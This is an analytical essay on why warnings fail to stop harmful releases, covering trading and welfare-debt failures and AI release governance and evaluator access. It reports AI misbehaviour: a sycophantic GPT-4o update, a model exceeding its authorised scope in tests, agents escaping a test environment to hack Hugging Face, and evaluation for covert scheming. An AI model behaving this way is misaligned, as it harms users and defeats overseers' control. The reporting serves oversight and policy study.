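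These people presumably had the authority to stop the router, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They also removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so they began to make the same error as the eighth.

According to the SEC, Knight could have prevented the losses if its monitoring had included the emails. That is plausible but not certain. A message that a function is disabled sounds harmless, and a reader would have had to ask why the router was trying to use something Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. The technicians failed to work this out during 45 minutes of obvious trouble, so they might also have failed in the 89 minutes before the market opened. But someone instructed to keep the router offline until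 the errors stopped could have prevented the loss without understanding them.

A simple blocking gate would have been more dependable. The SEC notes that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For each customer order, such a gate could require:

shares sent to exchanges − shares cancelled or rejected ≤ shares the customer ordered

The router would stop as soon as the condition became false, probably within the first few surplus trades. The gate would not need to detect Power Peg or any other specific fault. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings.

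### JPMorgan: more than 330 breaches in four months

The traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office chose their own trades, so this case is less automated than the other three. Risk measurement was automated. Models estimated how much the office's portfolio of complex financial instruments might lose, and the bank compared the estimates with limits. The portfolio lost $6.2 billion in what became known as the London Whale trades, according to a Los Angeles Times (2013) report on a US Senate subcommittee's investigation.

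Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investment site's digest of the Senate report, recounts that the office breached its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times from 1 January to 30 April 2012, or about four times per trading day. The total may overstate the number of separate problems, since one oversized position that exceeded five limits for 66 trading days would also produce 330 breaches. It also counts breaches of advisories, which are milder than limits.

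A much more specific warning came in February 2012, when a risk measure projected that the trades could lose $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* article about both the projection and the response. The projection was close to the actual loss, but a single figure can be close by luck. To judge whether the manager was unreasonable, one would need to know how often the measure had been badly wrong before.

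The warnings also reached the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* reports that the bank sent the regulator documents that revealed the breaches. The regulator's officials told a Senate hearing that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The regulator had the power to intervene, but a report of a breach did not oblige it to do so.

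The limits evidently did not stop the bank's traders, who continued through more than 330 breaches. Instead, the bank changed how it measured risk. Mother Jones traces approval of the changes to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The Senate investigators also criticised the approval of a new risk model when follow-up work had not been done.

A change of model can end a breach without making anyone safer. If x is the portfolio, m the model and L the limit, there is a breach whenever:

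m(x) > L

A bank that exceeds its risk limit can sell part of the portfolio, raise the limit or replace the model. Only selling reduces the risk. Suppose the limit is $100 million and the old model puts the possible loss at $130 million. If a new model puts it at $65 million, the bank is back within its limit, and the traders can enlarge the same portfolio by about half before exceeding it again.

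A new model may be more accurate than the old one, so a lower estimate does not prove bad faith, though Mother Jones presents the change as a way around the rules. Whatever the motive, a bank that changes its model during a run of breaches loses its best evidence of whether they have ended. It could keep that evidence by running both models and holding traders to the stricter result until someone outside the trading unit has reviewed the difference.

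### Robodebt: rulings that covered one debt at a time

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. APRA, the country's financial regulator, notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), its summary of the official inquiry, that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The department took a person's income for a longer period, usually a tax year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights used to calculate benefits. If the result exceeded the income the person had declared, the difference could become a debt. The plan was to match data and raise debts in some 866,857 instances, according to a passage of the inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

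Suppose a student spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no income, then works for 13 fortnights at $1,200 each and claims nothing. The rules reduce benefits by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $300 a fortnight, and she has claimed exactly what she was owed. But the program averages her income over all 26 fortnights, which assigns $600 to each. It therefore calculates that she was overpaid by $150 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and produces a debt of $1,950, although she owes nothing.

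An expert who reported to the inquiry explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings through the whole year. That would not be a problem for people with steady wages, but many people on benefits don't have them. He thinks averaging served students especially badly, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. The minister Bill Shorten told parliament, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, that from 2016 the tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis of averaging. Shorten was attacking the previous government, but the inquiry's findings on the tribunal support this part of his account.

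The department received these rulings as the losing party. Unlike the other checks described here, the tribunal could overturn the decision in front of it. It acted as a blocking gate for a single debt, although only after the debt had been raised. Its rulings were only advisory on the method that produced the debts, since each one bound the department only in that person's case. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and went on averaging.

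Such a gate corrects very few decisions if most people do not appeal. If a is the share of wrong debts that people appeal and w is the share of those appeals they win, then:

share of wrong debts corrected = a × w

If one in a hundred people with a wrong debt appeals and every appeal succeeds, 99% of the wrong debts remain. The tribunal could therefore have decided every case correctly and barely reduced the total. The people least able to deal with a government letter were probably among the least likely to appeal.

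The department could have tested the rulings by appealing to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions are public. Neither it nor the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, did so. The Canberra Times quotes the inquiry's conclusion that this shielded Social Services from bad publicity about the content and number of the decisions. A department may reasonably disagree with a low-level ruling that sets no precedent, but if it believes its method is lawful, it has good reason to seek a decision that settles the matter, especially after losing several times on the same point.

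By the end of 2016 the scheme was also under heavy public criticism, but the government continued it until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful, and a class action led to a settlement that Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* calls one of the biggest against the Australian government.

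The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) treats the tribunal as one of several checks that did not or could not stop the scheme. The others included the lawyers involved, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (who investigates complaints about government) and the information commissioner's office. The limited reach of a ruling is therefore only part of the explanation. The passages that Self-Employed Australia reproduces also refer to dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. A better appeals system might not have stopped officials determined to hide the problem, though public rulings would have made hiding it harder.

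Several of the inquiry's recommendations address the gap. One is a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to the department's attention. The Australian Government counts 56 recommendations in the report and has accepted all of them, in full or in principle.

### What each warning lacked

The four checks differed in how much power they had and in who received their results:

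| | Citigroup | Knight Capital | JPMorgan | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 646 soft blocks in one pop-up | 97 emails | More than 330 breaches of limits and advisories | A series of tribunal rulings |
| Who received it | The trader who had made the mistake | A group of staff | Bank managers and the regulator | The department that ran the scheme |
| What it could stop | Nothing, once the trader clicked | Nothing | Nothing automatically | One debt at a time |
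| What followed | $1.4bn of unintended sales | More than 4 million unintended trades | $6.2bn of losses | About three more years of averaging |

At Citigroup, the warning was too easy to dismiss, and the person who could dismiss it had just made the mistake and was the least likely to notice it. No one at Knight was responsible for acting on the emails. JPMorgan had no fixed consequence for breaching its limits, so a breach led to a discussion about the trades or the model. The tribunal's rulings had consequences and an obvious recipient, but they affected only the individual case.

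These descriptions cover only the most obvious fault in each case, and most cases had more than one. A desk at Citigroup was formally responsible for the 284 alerts, but it had other duties that morning. Knight's $2 million account limit had no more consequence than JPMorgan's limits did. A firm that repaired only the most obvious fault could easily have had the same accident. If Knight had assigned someone to read the emails, for example, that person would still have needed an instruction to keep the router offline.

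The faults also need different repairs. Turning the warning into a hard stop suits a basket of shares worth $444 billion, because no trader on that desk could have meant to sell so much. It suits the tribunal less well, because a ruling in one person's favour may depend on facts that apply to nobody else. A more sensible rule there might be to suspend the method after a certain number of losses on the same legal point, until a higher court or tribunal has decided it. JPMorgan's limits fall in between, since a bank may have good reasons to exceed a limit for a day, but a fixed deadline for reducing the position would have prevented four months of breaches.

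### What these cases cannot show

All four cases are known because they ended badly. Regulators and parliaments rarely investigate an ignored warning that led to no harm, so the cases can't show how often that happens. Suppose the traders at a large firm dismiss 100,000 warnings a year, and five of those warnings concern a costly mistake. An investigator who looks only at the five losses will find a dismissed warning behind each one, but will miss the 99,995 warnings that were safe to dismiss.

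Both would be right, but the second includes the figures needed to decide whether to replace the warnings with hard stops. If each stop costs $100 in delay and staff time, the firm would pay $10 million a year to prevent five mistakes, which is worthwhile only if the mistakes cost more than $2 million each on average. Citigroup's cost $48 million, but the average can't be estimated from an investigation into the largest error in years. Trials that compare warnings with hard stops are a better guide than case histories.

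Two other groups are missing. The first is warnings that somebody acted on, which prevented a loss and so left nothing to investigate. The second is disasters that had no warning. Without both groups, nobody can calculate how much safer a firm becomes by acting on its warnings.

Hindsight also makes warnings easier to find. A firm with dozens of monitoring programs may well have had an unrelated false alarm on the day of an accident, so an investigator could find an ignored warning after almost any loss. This objection is weak for the warnings at Citigroup and Knight, because the fault itself produced them, and for the tribunal's rulings, which concerned the method at issue. It is stronger for JPMorgan's risk measure, whose earlier record matters a great deal.

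Firms could fill much of this gap by checking a sample of their own overrides. At Citigroup, reviewing a few hundred overrides a year would have shown how often the soft blocks were right and how often traders dismissed them anyway.

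## Who can stop an AI release when a test finds a problem?

Leading AI companies decide for themselves whether to release the models they build. Internal safety staff and outside testers can report a problem, but they usually can't block the release. Their findings go to executives who must also consider revenue and competitors.

### Who advises and who decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, contains the company's main rules for models that could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks, or that could speed up AI research itself. Before a release, staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own safety leaders. A second report describes the planned safeguards. The group can recommend release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more evidence, but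 OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The board has a separate power. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee would have the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. The rule for a release is therefore roughly:

Release = L ∧ B

L is 1 if leadership approves the release, and B is 1 if the board committee does not delay it. The advisory group's recommendation does not appear, although it may well persuade either of them. If S is 1 when the group recommends release, a group with the power to block would change the rule to:

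Release = S ∧ L ∧ B

The two rules give different results only when the group objects and the others do not. Suppose the group finds that a model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks are too weak, and the chief executive thinks they are good enough. Under the first rule, the model is released unless the board committee steps in. But the framework makes such a disagreement harder to hide, because OpenAI must document the group's reasoning and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation.

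A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sounds stricter. It explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further measures lower the risk to that level, but the company itself decides what is acceptable. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added that the older framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

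The older framework has two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical" capability. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the 2025 version. A rewrite had been under way since at least August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

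In the meantime, OpenAI did pause one kind of training for two weeks and hold back its largest planned training run. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, which made this a fail-closed gate. Leadership can evidently block work without giving anyone else a veto, but it can also lift the block.

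The advisory group relies on other staff for its evidence, and accounts differ on how OpenAI organises them. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays both this report and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive shared the final decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. Requiring two people to agree is closer to the second formula than to the first, though both work for the company.

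The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires any model that reaches a critical capability level to have a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. General release has to wait until a company governance body finds the argument adequate. This body can formally block a release, but its members answer to the same company as the people who want to launch.

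### When a pause depends on competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The rewritten policy dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

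Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones and make the world less safe. That could well be true of a single company, but it creates a problem when several companies follow the same rule. Suppose three laboratories would each pause only with a lead of at least six months, and the first is three months ahead of the second. If all three find the same dangerous fault in their newest models, none will pause. The rule stops a release only when one laboratory is far ahead, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is weakest.

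OpenAI has a related clause that lets it lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't rule one out, because a company can stay slightly more protective than a rival while both keep lowering their standards.

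### GPT-4o: a bad feeling against good numbers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI released a model update even though some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It chose to rely on the measured results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

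The user trial may have favoured the faulty version, since people often enjoy flattery. If users prefer a faulty version to a sound one, a test of user preference flags the sound version more often, so the test's J (detection rate minus false alarm rate) is below zero. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but no more relevant to finding the fault.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the numbers looked good. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. The company also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and run an early trial phase with users who volunteered.

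None of this changed who decides. The *Preparedness Framework* would not have helped either, because flattery is not among the severe risks it covers. It is also hard to write a rule based on an expert's vague unease. If testers felt uneasy about one update in three and most of those updates were fine, a company that blocked them all would soon stop asking for testers' impressions. A record of past impressions and what happened afterwards would show how much weight to give testers' unease.

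### GPT-5.5: a repair that nobody outside could confirm

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a weakness in the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had brought in had confirmed the fix in the final version. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration before the release.

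The check detected a fault, and the company received the finding and acted on it. But the people who had found the fault did not check the corrected version. In the loan pipeline, an application that the income check sends back for correction has to pass the check again before the loan is paid out. GPT-5.5, by contrast, was released based on the developer's own statement that the correction had worked.

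Transformer argues that outside testing is of limited use if the testers can't confirm that a model is safe to release and the company has no duty to listen to them. It makes the same complaint about Anthropic and the other leading developers. It also concedes that the repaired safeguards may be sound, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. The case is therefore evidence of a gap in the procedure but does not show that the release was dangerous.

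The gap would close if, after a serious finding, the tester who made it had to retest the repaired version before launch. The developer would need to give the tester the final version early enough, and a tester without spare staff could delay the release for reasons unrelated to safety. Outside tests are currently optional. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI arranges independent evaluation of a model's capabilities when it considers deeper testing warranted and such testing is available and feasible.

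### GPT-6.1 Astra: the company stops itself

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its newest model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. An agent with this fault might, for example, change files that its user had asked it only to read.

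| | GPT-4o update | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | April 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who found the problem | Some of OpenAI's expert testers | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI, in its own tests |
| The finding | Behaviour "felt" slightly off | A weakness in the safeguards | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| What OpenAI did | Released it, then withdrew it | Changed the safeguards and released it | Shelved the public release |

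Several things besides a lesson from the first case could explain why OpenAI delayed the release. The third finding was much more specific, and it concerned a danger the company had just experienced. In July, a large group of its agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After that, releasing an agent known to exceed its instructions would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, so the delay probably cost it less than it would have cost a company without a current product.

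Three decisions at one company aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. They do show that a developer will sometimes stop a release because of an internal finding, even with no outside authority to force it. Outsiders can't tell how often developers overrule such findings, because companies have little reason to publicise cases where they released anyway and nothing went wrong.

### What outside assessors were promised

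The Hugging Face attack increased pressure on the laboratories to let outsiders inspect them. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An embedded evaluator works inside the company with its internal systems, instead of testing a finished model from outside. The letter sets out five conditions:

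- Evaluators are independent. The company does not own or govern them, they have no other significant business with it, and no payment depends on their findings.
- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and they can say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, and can speak directly to the board.
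- The company cannot retaliate over an unflattering result, whether by suing or by cutting off funding.
- Access matches that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

None of the conditions includes the power to block or delay a release. Direct contact with the board comes closest. An evaluator who finds a serious fault at OpenAI could take it to the committee that can delay a launch, without first persuading the executives who want to proceed.

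### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and other reports add some of the limits:

| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to |
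| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then assess monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Examining this stage improves on testing a finished model, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its aims, and that outsiders should also examine earlier versions and the rewards used in training.

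The assessors will also have more time than their predecessors. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Together they had 18 working days. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or around 500 working days if they are there full time.

None of the reported terms allows an assessor to delay a release. The four assessments are advisory gates, and most are not tied to a particular launch. If Apollo's team found in its second month that training had rewarded a model for deceiving users, it could tell OpenAI at once but could not require the company to wait for the report before releasing the model.

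### What the assessors may see and publish

The strongest objections concern access to people. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

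Assessors who can request any document still have to know which one to request. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitoring program was switched off for two days in August. The assessors may have access to the logs for those days, but among months of records they will probably look at them only if the engineer mentions the shutdown. An engineer who has to go through the company first may decide not to mention it.

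*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

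In the example, Apollo could publish the engineer's information if it independently found the gap in the logs. If OpenAI had withheld the logs for security reasons and refused to confirm the gap, Apollo could report that it had asked for confirmation and received none, so readers would learn that something was missing but not what. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists technical infeasibility, security and intellectual property as grounds for withholding material.

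These terms are still better than those of an earlier pilot. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes, the same gap as with GPT-5.5.

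AI companies have a legitimate reason for some of these limits. They worry that assessors who work with several competing laboratories could carry trade secrets from one to another. An OpenAI spokesperson said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Apollo describes its pilot as an ambitious first step. METR can still set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

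Critics compare the terms with what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation isn't independent if its subject approves the investigators and chooses whom they may interview. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of the pledge of employee-level access.

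Both of his points seem right. The agreements clearly improve on what outsiders could see a year earlier, but they fail the Forum's fifth condition, because a senior employee who assesses risk at OpenAI does not need permission to talk to a colleague.

The four organisations also differ in their independence. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the group accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire had declined. Its refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might one day sell to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

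### The dispute over three dismissed researchers

In early October 2026, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were dismissed.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. The company said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It did not give details, saying that it generally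 keeps employment matters private.

The researchers believe the stated reason was a pretext. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no specifics and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He thinks the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers also wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

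Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers can't rebut an accusation that nobody has spelled out to them. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone may break a rule on confidential information to help an outside investigator, and a company may enforce that rule more strictly against a critic than others. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observes that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but most of them had no more evidence than anyone else.

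Whoever is right, an employee who sees a colleague lose his job after dealing with METR, and who doesn't know what the colleague did wrong, has good reason to tell the next assessor as little as possible. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. A written rule on what staff may share with an assessor, with a right to see the evidence behind any accusation, would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

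### What the law can compel

OpenAI also presented the November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six technology companies signed this accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported at the signing that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored its auditor would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

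California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the company's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk has some legal force. But OpenAI wrote the criteria, and the state would find it much easier to prove that the company had skipped a promised test than that it had misjudged an acceptable level of risk.

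Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. According to Transformer, an earlier Illinois bill would have had auditors verify that companies comply with their own safety policies. Such audits would address a weakness, since outsiders now mostly have to take a company's word that it followed its procedure. But they would not strengthen a weak policy. If a policy lets the chief executive overrule the safety group, an auditor who finds that this happened will report that the company complied.

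Among outside bodies, the European Commission comes closest to having the power to stop a release. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

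Unlike a release gate, this power does not require a developer to get the Commission's approval before a launch, so the Commission will usually act on a model that people are already using. That can work if the company runs the model on its own computers, because it can switch the service off in Europe. It works much less well if the developer has published the model's files, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it.

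A lawsuit comes later still. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The state will have to prove these allegations. If the case goes ahead, it can seek internal documents and sworn testimony, including from employees OpenAI has not put on any list.

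## Under what organisational conditions do findings have no effect?

A manager who releases a system despite a finding has overruled it if she first considered how likely it was to be right and weighed that against the consequences of a delay. This can be the right decision. If she never made that comparison, she has ignored the finding, and the release can only turn out well by luck.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. One interviewee worked on an app that would show an employer its workers' locations. He proposed switching the tracking off whenever a worker left the site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the proposal as too much work.

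Another interviewee had to round down GPS coordinates in a program that assessed whether properties were eligible for insurance. He worried that the rounding would wrongly deny cover to people near a boundary, so he suggested a third answer, "maybe", which would trigger a further check. The client cut him off and said she didn't care. The first engineer's manager overruled him, perhaps wrongly, whereas this client refused to consider the problem.

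The outcome doesn't show whether a manager considered a finding before overriding it or simply ignored it. If she correctly judges that certain findings have a 10% chance of being right, about one in ten of the releases she allows will still have a fault. A written reason is better evidence, as long as she wrote it before the outcome was known and it addresses the finding. A reason picked from a list, as in Fannie Mae's appraisal portal, takes a few seconds to select and could be given in either case.

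An organisation can also check its overrides as a group. Suppose the lender's managers overruled 50 findings in two years, each time estimating a 10% chance that the finding was right. If those estimates were accurate, about five findings should prove right. If 20 do, the managers are underestimating the risk, or writing down whatever figure justifies the release.

Surveys rarely distinguish findings that were ignored from findings that were rejected for good reason. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not implement. That figure includes auditors with only one unimplemented recommendation, even if the client had a good reason to refuse it.

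### When is it worth stopping?

Stopping is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability of a fault given the alarm, and L is the loss from going ahead if there is a fault. C is the cost of the delay, which the organisation incurs whether or not there is a fault.

Suppose the lender's validators report that a new version of the credit model underestimates default among self-employed drivers. Similar findings have been right 30% of the time. If this one is right, releasing the version will cost $400,000 in bad loans before anyone notices. Holding it for three weeks to investigate will cost $60,000 in lost profit. The expected loss from releasing it is 0.3 × $400,000, or $120,000, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the lender should hold the release.

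The break-even probability is C/L, which is 15% here. If such findings were right only 10% of the time, the expected loss would be $40,000, and a manager would have a good reason to overrule the validators and release the version.

The rule assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If three weeks of investigation found and repaired only half of the real faults, the benefit would fall to $60,000, which barely covers the cost of the delay. The manager also has to estimate p, which is often a guess for a new kind of finding, but only needs to judge whether it is above or below 15%.

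### When someone else bears the loss

The person who decides may bear much more of one cost than of the other. If s is the decider's share of the loss and t is her share of the cost of delay, she gains from stopping only when:

p × s × L > t × C

Suppose the head of lending decides on releases, and her bonus depends on this quarter's loans. She therefore feels the full cost of a delay. The bad loans will appear next year, when she may have another job, so she feels only part of that loss. This is how likely a finding would have to be right before she gained from stopping:

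| Her share of the loss | Break-even probability | Her choice when p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | stop |
| 60% | 25% | stop |
| 30% | 50% | release |
| 10% | 150% | release |

With a 10% share, she would release the version even if the fault were certain. Paying for better tests or more persuasive validators would not change her decision, because neither can raise p above 100%. Changing her bonus would do more good. Only the ratio of the two shares matters, so a manager who bore 5% of both costs would make the same choices as the lender.

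Pay and promotion at technology companies seem to create this imbalance. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at such companies. They concluded that companies were likely to judge product staff by launch deadlines and measures such as revenue and user numbers, so careful work on an ethical concern could harm a career.

The imbalance can also arise between an organisation and the public. In the insurance case, the client would presumably have paid for the further checks, while homeowners would have borne the loss from a wrong refusal. People who received wrong Robodebt notices also bore the loss until the courts became involved. Liability can correct this by making the organisation pay for the harm, though often only years later.

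A validator may have the opposite incentive, to stop every release, if her employer blames her for every fault she misses but never for a delay.

### What bank supervisors mean by effective challenge

American bank supervisors have tried to define the conditions under which criticism of a model leads to changes. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised JPMorgan during the London Whale trades, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about appropriate changes.

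According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, effective challenge of a model depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are stronger when they are separate from the model's developers and when the bank's pay and culture support criticism. Competence is the technical skill to analyse the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the bank and senior management's backing.

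A bank can get little from its validators if it is weak at detecting faults, reporting them or acting on the reports, even if it is strong at the other two. Suppose validators detect 80% of faults and report 90% of those, but managers act on only 10% of the reports. About 7% of faults then lead to a change. Perfect detection would raise this to 9%, while acting on half of the reports would raise it to 36%.

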